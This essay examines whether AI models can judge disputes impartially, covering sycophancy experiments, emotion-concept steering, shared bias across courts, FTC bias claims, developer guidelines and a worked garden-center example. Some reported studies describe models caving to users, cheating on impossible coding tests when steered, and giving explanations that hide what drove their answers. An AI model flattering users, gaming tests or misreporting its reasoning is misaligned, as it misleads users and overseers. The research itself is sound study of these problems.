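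Then the researchers showed the models ten predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two predictors. The algorithm was right 90% of the time and the human 50% in half the trials, and the reverse was true in the other half. An unbiased model should have chosen the algorithm about half the time. When the predictions were about reoffending, the models chose it in 70% of trials, including some where it was the worse predictor, although they had earlier said they trusted humans more.

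In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models, including GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. These were much better at picking the more accurate predictor, and their bets showed almost no bias. Their stated trust in humans and algorithms was almost equal, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than the old models had. An audit of the 2024 models would therefore have been a poor guide to how the newer ones behave.

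### Can a model pick up a user's mood?

A language model brings no feelings of its own to a quarrel, but its answers can reflect the feelings of the person asking. For example, a woman who is furious with her brother for selling their late mother's piano might describe the quarrel to a model, and it might agree that he was callous. If the brother, who is short of money and grieving, described the same quarrel, the model might agree that he had little choice.

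Language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with people in order to please them. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints about its flattery. A paired-case test can detect sycophancy by presenting the model with the same dispute as told by each side. If the model sides with the teller both times, at least one of its answers is wrong.

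Suttle and Lillis found a striking example in a second experiment. They had each model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. In one version, the argument came with a fresh description of the case. In the other, it came as the user's reply to the model's own earlier answer. The arguments were equally strong, but the share of decisions that changed could be very different:

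| Model | Argument with a fresh description | Argument as the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74% | 46% |

The Claude models gave way much more often when they seemed to be disagreeing with a user, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did the reverse, sticking more closely to answers they had already given. Suttle and Lillis add that hearing both sides largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. A model that reads both parties' claims, as the AI Arbitrator does, is therefore safer in this respect than one that a distressed person consults alone.

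Emotional wording can also influence models without any pressure to agree. In the CALM test, an emotional tone swayed models that were grading written answers. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared the advice models gave to patients with an unburst brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Some patients feared that it would burst and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with sympathy in 85% of its answers to the first group and 40% of its answers to the second. It opened with its recommendation in 4.5% and 30% of answers, respectively. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy to either group. A doctor may also comfort a frightened patient before giving her the same advice as anyone else, so a change of tone is a bias only if the recommendation changes too.

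In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. On a scale from 20 to 80, its score was about 31 at first, rose to about 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events such as accidents and violence, and then fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. A person with a score of 68 would be very anxious, but GPT-4 was trained to continue text, so one would expect its answers to fit the frightening accounts it had just read. The experiment did not test whether the model made worse decisions afterwards.

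### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations instead of asking it how it felt. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded its activations as it processed the stories, and averaged them by emotion to get a pattern for each one, such as "calm" or "desperate". The patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose rose toward a dangerous level.

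The researchers then strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model was answering, a technique called steering. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, the model normally explained politely that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With "loving" strengthened, it told him that he had a gift. Kindness toward the person in front of you can distort people's judgment too, as it did for the volunteers who moved Sheri up the waiting list.

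In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers weakened the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the reasoning sometimes read as calm and methodical even while the strengthened pattern was pushing the model to cheat. As with the 63 CVs, someone reading the reasoning would not have known what was influencing the result.

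Steering experiments show that these patterns can change behavior, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, and none of the experiments involved a verdict or a sentence. A moving letter from a victim's mother might activate the "sad" pattern without changing the ruling.

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't show whether the model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior that resemble those of an emotional person. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even this term is too strong, because an emotion reorganizes the whole way a creature processes information. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body to act, and lasts for a while. In their view, Claude has learned to represent the concept of fear, and that representation affects its output in the same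 way as anything else in the conversation.

This dispute hardly matters to a defendant, though it might matter a great deal to the model if the model were conscious. If a model gives a defendant a longer sentence because the victim's brother wrote an angry letter, he has the same complaint whether the model felt anger, represented it or merely responded to the letter's wording.

The research supports one part of the argument for machines. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that persisted in the model's activity from one moment to the next, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. If a court starts a new conversation for each case and the system stores no memories between them, a harrowing murder trial in the morning can't affect a shoplifting case in the afternoon. Human judges can't start afresh in this way, but doing so protects a model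 only against influences from outside the case.

### One model, one bias

Human judges are biased in different directions, and some of their biases cancel out. Suppose that half the judges in a country approve applicants from group A 10 percentage points more often than similar applicants from group B, and the other half favor group B by 8 points. Overall, group A has an advantage of 1 point. If the government replaces all the judges with a single language model that favors group A by 3 points in every case, that advantage rises to 3 points.

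The model is less biased than any judge an individual applicant might have faced, but it widens the approval gap between the groups. If each group makes 500,000 applications a year, group B gets 15,000 fewer approvals than group A under the model, compared with 5,000 fewer under the judges. As with shared hiring software, a rejected applicant may also face the same bias again, here on appeal.

The bias may vary with the prompt and the model. Karvonen and Marks found that a few lines about the employer could make it appear or disappear, so two companies using the same model might treat the same applicant differently. Lerman and Dover found that different models sometimes disagreed about the same person, with one rewarding a trait that another penalized. A government that chose one supplier for all its courts could be choosing which group benefits, perhaps without anyone involved knowing.

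A shared bias is easier to find and correct than a thousand separate ones. The auditor in the loan example detected a 3-point gap with 1,000 pairs. Testing each human judge as thoroughly would take 1,000 pairs per judge, and the judges would soon notice that they were seeing every case twice. Once the developer corrects the model, the correction reaches every court that uses it. The next version could also introduce a new bias in all of those courts, so the auditor would have to repeat the test after each update.

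## How should an AI system describe its own impartiality and limits?

Few people who ask a language model to settle a quarrel will see an audit of the model, so they have to rely on its description of itself and their existing beliefs about machines. If they assume that a judge without feelings has no prejudices, a carelessly worded self-description can reinforce that mistake.

### Who gets angry at an algorithm?

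In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), American volunteers read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where applications got one to five stars. Some volunteers read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars, and others that an algorithm had.

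The 230 volunteers rated the algorithm as more objective than the specialist, by 51 to 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, although both had done the same thing. The difference is partly reasonable because the researchers measured objectivity in part by asking whether the decider was "data-driven", and an algorithm can rely entirely on data and still discriminate.

In a second study with 770 people, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. The belief that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference. The researchers had recruited more volunteers after the first batch gave an inconclusive result, which can make a chance pattern look like a finding. But five further studies found the same gap, for race and age as well as gender. The gap was smallest in the largest of these, a survey of 1,503 people in Britain. Technology workers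 in Norway also showed the gap, even those who knew more about AI.

People may be right to be less angry with software, since it can't dislike women. But they were also less likely to hold the company legally liable, even though the women lost the same jobs either way. Outrage rose when volunteers learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm, so people can direct their anger at the humans responsible if they know who those humans are.

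In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) also found that people, including members of stigmatized groups, thought algorithms were more likely than humans to treat everyone equally. This belief made them less willing to act against decisions that might be discriminatory and more willing to endorse stereotypes. Presumably, if a judge they consider neutral keeps rejecting women, people start to think women are worse at the job.

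Other results point the opposite way. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, and it isn't clear why their results differ. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) found that women, older people and racial minorities reacted worse to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a human would. An algorithm can give that impression by using a stand-in for race, such as a ZIP code. The paper also cites a 2018 survey in which 61% of Black Americans and 49% of white Americans considered criminal justice algorithms unfair.

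The research closest to the argument about emotional judges is by Chao and Choi at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In six experiments, more than 2,500 people imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake, such as a colleague taking credit for their work or an accident they had caused. They thought a favorable decision was fair whoever made it, but thought an unfavorable one was fairer if it came from an AI, because they saw the AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial. They were also less inclined to appeal the AI's decision.

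In the courtroom experiments, people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, so this effect is not universal. Where it occurs, an employer could use it to make bad decisions easier to accept. Chao and Choi think the main danger is that employees will resign themselves to AI decisions rather than rebel against them.

### The company that claimed "zero" bias

Companies that sell AI have a reason to encourage the belief that it is impartial. IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no evidence for this. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people,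 plus computer-made variants.

IntelliVision settled with the FTC, whose final order bars the company from making claims about its software's accuracy or lack of bias unless it relies on "competent and reliable testing". Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, so the company had to be able to support every meaning that a reasonable customer might give it. He noted that the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race, but he did not want the FTC to decide that unequal error rates are what bias means. Someone else might judge bias by the developers' intentions, or by how carefully they had tried to avoid creating disparities.

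By that reasoning, anyone selling a risk score to courts would be unwise to call it unbiased without saying in what sense. A judge might take the word to mean any of several kinds of equal treatment. An imperfect score can't provide all of them when groups reoffend at different rates, so testing could not support the unqualified claim.

The law has become less predictable since then. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, proposed a policy in July under which companies that train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups might break the same law IntelliVision was accused of breaking. So might companies that comply with a Colorado law against AI discrimination in employment. The FTC has also set aside a 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it thought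 the order unduly burdened innovation. Unlike IntelliVision's case, which was about the company's own claims, Rytr's was about how customers might misuse its writing service.

The IntelliVision case and the July proposal both rely on a law against deceiving customers, so a developer that publishes which gaps it measured and what it changed is probably legally safer than one that promises fairness in general. The IntelliVision case was about marketing, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's remark to one user counts as its developer's claim. But a developer that trained a chatbot to call itself objective would have trouble arguing that the remark was an accident.

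### Three policies

An AI model without feelings can still favor women, or the person typing, so its lack of feelings doesn't show that it is impartial. Claiming objectivity on those grounds is the simplest policy for a developer whose model is asked for an impartial opinion, and it has some merit. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't carry a bad mood from one to the next, and a person who believes a decision was impartial may stop fighting over it. In Chao and Choi's experiments, people who accepted an unfavorable decision were also more willing to put effort into later tasks. But getting people to accept a decision is only worthwhile if the decision was a good one.

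A cautious developer might prefer the model to decline all judgments, so that it makes no false claim about its fairness and a human stays responsible for the decision. Declining to give a verdict may well be right in a custody dispute or a criminal case. As a general policy, though, it keeps the model from doing what it does well, such as applying a clear rule to agreed facts. It also sends users back to the human they mistrusted without helping them judge whether their complaint is reasonable.

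The third policy is to state specific strengths and limits that somebody has tested. A lending company might tell applicants that its model approved women 3 percentage points more often than men in 1,000 pairs of applications differing only in gender, and that nobody has tested it for age bias. A 70-year-old applicant could use that information. The FTC's order and Ferguson's statement also support claims of this kind, because the lender has said what it measured and can produce the test.

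This policy takes more work than the others. Someone has to test the model in the setting where people actually use it, since a few lines about an employer were enough to bring out racial gaps in hiring decisions. The results go out of date with each new version. A developer can also overclaim by publishing only the tests its model passed. Even so, this is the only one of the three policies that lets users learn when to trust the model.

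### What can a model know about its own bias?

In the loan example, the bias appeared only when the auditor compared paired applications, and no single conversation contains that comparison. A model assessing one woman's application would have to work out what it would have decided if the name had been a man's. To estimate the overall gap, it would have to do this correctly for hundreds of applications.

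Some research suggests that models have a limited ability to describe themselves accurately, so a model's account of itself can be better than a guess. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own responses to imagined prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from records of its behavior. The first model's predictions were better, so it seemed to have some information about itself that an observer lacked. It had this advantage on simple questions but not on more complicated tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers.

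An AI system can also be badly wrong about why it made a particular decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, this time putting hints about the answer in the questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the CV experiment, race and sex likewise changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions without appearing in its reasons. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but that would need testing too.

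People are not much better at this. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. An angry manager's claim that his anger made no difference is much like a model's claim that it has no bias, except that an auditor can run the model a thousand times to test it.

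A model could learn the results of its own bias tests by reading them, but its training text mostly dates from before its release. What it has read about AI bias therefore usually describes earlier models, which may have had different biases. Its developer would have to put the current results in its instructions or let it look them up.

The statements a model might make about itself therefore need different kinds of support:

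| Statement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "I have heard only one side." | The conversation itself |
| "I'm not tired from earlier cases." | How the system works, including whether it stores memories |
| "I gain nothing if you win." | Who runs the system and how they make money |
| "Your angry wording didn't affect my answer." | The same case in neutral wording, run several times |
| "I treat men and women alike." | Many paired cases of the relevant kind |
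| "I'm fairer than your manager." | The same cases given to the model and the manager, with a standard for judging both |

A model can honestly make the first statement on its own, but the last three need outside testing. The third is harder to establish than it seems, because an employer's chatbot may serve the employer's interests, and even an independent chatbot belongs to a company that wants its users to return.

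### What do developers ask of their models?

*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not expressing "more or less confidence than it actually has", and not to create a false impression through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". The second rule covers a model that tells a worried employee only that it never gets angry, because the employee will probably take that statement as a promise of fairness, even if it is accurate.

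The constitution objects just as strongly to evasion. It calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice", and it lists "excessive caveats" among the things that make an answer longer and worse. It also includes "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values Claude should weigh, and asks for "balanced perspectives where relevant". A business that builds a product on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics. That is sensible for a tool that helps students practice one side of a debate, but a tenant using a landlord's complaints chatbot would want to know if they had been turned off.

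Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect "the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior". Earlier Claude models fell well short of this in the experiments on hints and CVs.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the values, honesty, includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about". Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Someone who asks a model to decide a dispute is offering to give up some of that agency. A model following this guidance would probably help them think the dispute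 through, though it could still offer an opinion.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is much like the old one. His main criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A request to judge an absent manager is a fairly hard case, because an honest model has reason both to say what it thinks and to admit how little it has heard.

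In September, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it plans to use in developing models from 2027. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control. In a workplace dispute, that suggests leaving the final decision to people. But people in full control can still decide badly because an AI system exaggerated its own fairness, so a rule about control can't replace a rule about how the system describes itself.

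The three companies emphasize different things, and Anthropic gives the most detail about false impressions. None of the passages described here deals with a person who picks an AI because it has no feelings. A developer has to work out how to handle that case from the general principles, which is easier with an example.

### Forty dead roses

Maya works at a garden center. Somebody left 40 potted roses outside on a frosty night, and they died. Her manager shouted at her in front of customers and canceled her $200 bonus. She tells a chatbot that bringing the roses in was her colleague Tom's job. She says her manager is too angry to be fair, so she wants the AI to decide who is right. She plans to show him the answer.

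An AI system would overclaim if it replied, "Because I have no emotions, I can look at this objectively. Your manager let anger cloud his judgment. The roses were Tom's responsibility, and you should get your bonus back."

Maya would like this reply, but nearly all of it goes beyond the evidence. The model's lack of feeling doesn't make it objective. It has no basis for judging whether anger clouded the manager's judgment, since he was angry about the roses and may have had good reason to blame her. The reply also relies on Maya's account of whose job it was, which is what she and her manager disagree about.

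An evasive reply would be: "As an AI, I'm not able to judge workplace disputes. There are often two sides to every story. You may wish to speak to your HR department."

Nothing here is harmful, but Maya learns nothing from it, and a small garden center may not have an HR department. The first sentence is also untrue, because a model, like a sensible friend, can identify which facts matter and explain what follows if Maya's account is right.

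A better reply might read:

> If the rota gave Tom the job of bringing the roses in, I think you should get your bonus back. If your manager had asked you to check on them before you left, he has more of a point. I can't tell which it was, because I've only heard your side. He may well have been too angry to listen, and shouting at you in front of customers was wrong whoever left the roses out, but he could still be right about whose job it was. I don't gain anything if you win or lose this, but AI models can lean toward the person they're talking to. You could check for that by asking him to write down what happened, then pasting both accounts into a new chat with the names changed and without saying which one is yours. I'd look at the rota first, though, because it's better evidence than my opinion.

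The reply begins with a verdict because Maya asked for one and the model has enough information to give a conditional answer. The condition is in the same sentence as the verdict because Maya intends to show the answer to her manager and might crop the screenshot. If the model put its doubts in a final paragraph, he could see only that "the AI" had ruled against him.

The second paragraph takes Maya's complaint about his anger seriously without treating it as proof. It is firm about the shouting because, if her account is true, no missing fact about the rota would excuse it. A model that qualified every claim equally would hide which ones it had good grounds for.

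The model then describes itself in one sentence: "I don't gain anything if you win or lose this." That claims less than saying it has no interests at all, which would be doubtful because its developer wants to keep customers. It then warns about the bias most likely to matter here. It could have added that tests have found gaps by gender and age in other models, but Maya can't use that to settle an argument about roses.

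The suggested check follows from research on persuasion, in which some models conceded far more often when a user made an argument than when the same argument appeared in a fresh description of the case. A new chat removes Maya's earlier messages, and hiding which account is hers prevents the model from favoring it to please her. If the chatbot stores memories between conversations, she should turn them off. She could also run the check twice, with the accounts in the opposite order the second time. If the answers differ, she shouldn't rely on any of them. Even if they agree, the model may still be wrong, because every copy of it could share the same mistake about how garden centers work. The manager may also refuse to write an account, and a version that Maya writes for him will probably be weaker than his own. The reply ends with the rota because of these limits.

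Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. Suppose 1,000 employees complain about an angry manager, and 400 of them were at fault. The overclaiming reply would tell those 400 that they were in the right. The conditional reply would be useful to everyone, including the 400, who might look at the rota and decide to drop the argument.

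### Does anyone take notice?

Some evidence suggests that warnings change people's minds. When Chao and Choi reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases, the participants no longer thought the AI was impartial, and they reacted to bad news the same way regardless of its source. But the reminder came from researchers rather than the AI, and no real bonuses were at stake.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment tested uncertainty about facts, so the result may not carry over to statements about bias.

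A warning can also reduce trust in opinions that are correct. Suppose a model gives opinions on 100 disputes and is right in 80 of them, and its users accept every opinion. A general warning about AI bias then makes them reject 30% of the opinions at random. They avoid 6 of the 20 wrong opinions but also reject 24 of the 80 right ones. Now suppose the model instead warns users only in the 30 disputes where it has heard just one side, and it is wrong in half of those. If users reject 40% of these opinions at random, they again avoid 6 wrong ones but lose only 6 right ones. The numbers are invented, but they show why a model should attach warnings to the opinions that are most likely to be wrong.

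The usual objection to disclaimers about bias is that people will stop reading them. This is a serious worry, given how people treat other standard warnings. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service required them to hand over their first-born child. Nearly all of them agreed, and 98% didn't mention the clause when asked about their concerns. If a chatbot added the same three lines about bias to every answer, even recipes, most users would soon stop reading them.

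Warning people about a bias can also backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. A model that admits it may lean toward the user could similarly seem candid while remaining just as biased. Developers still have to reduce the bias itself, and a model that can easily ask for the other side's account should do so before giving a verdict.

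The reply to Maya mentions only a limit that matters in her case and gives her something to do about it, which is meant to keep the warning from becoming boilerplate. It isn't known whether this works, but a developer could test it fairly easily by giving some users the specific warning, others a standard disclaimer and the rest no warning, then comparing how many in each group check the rota.
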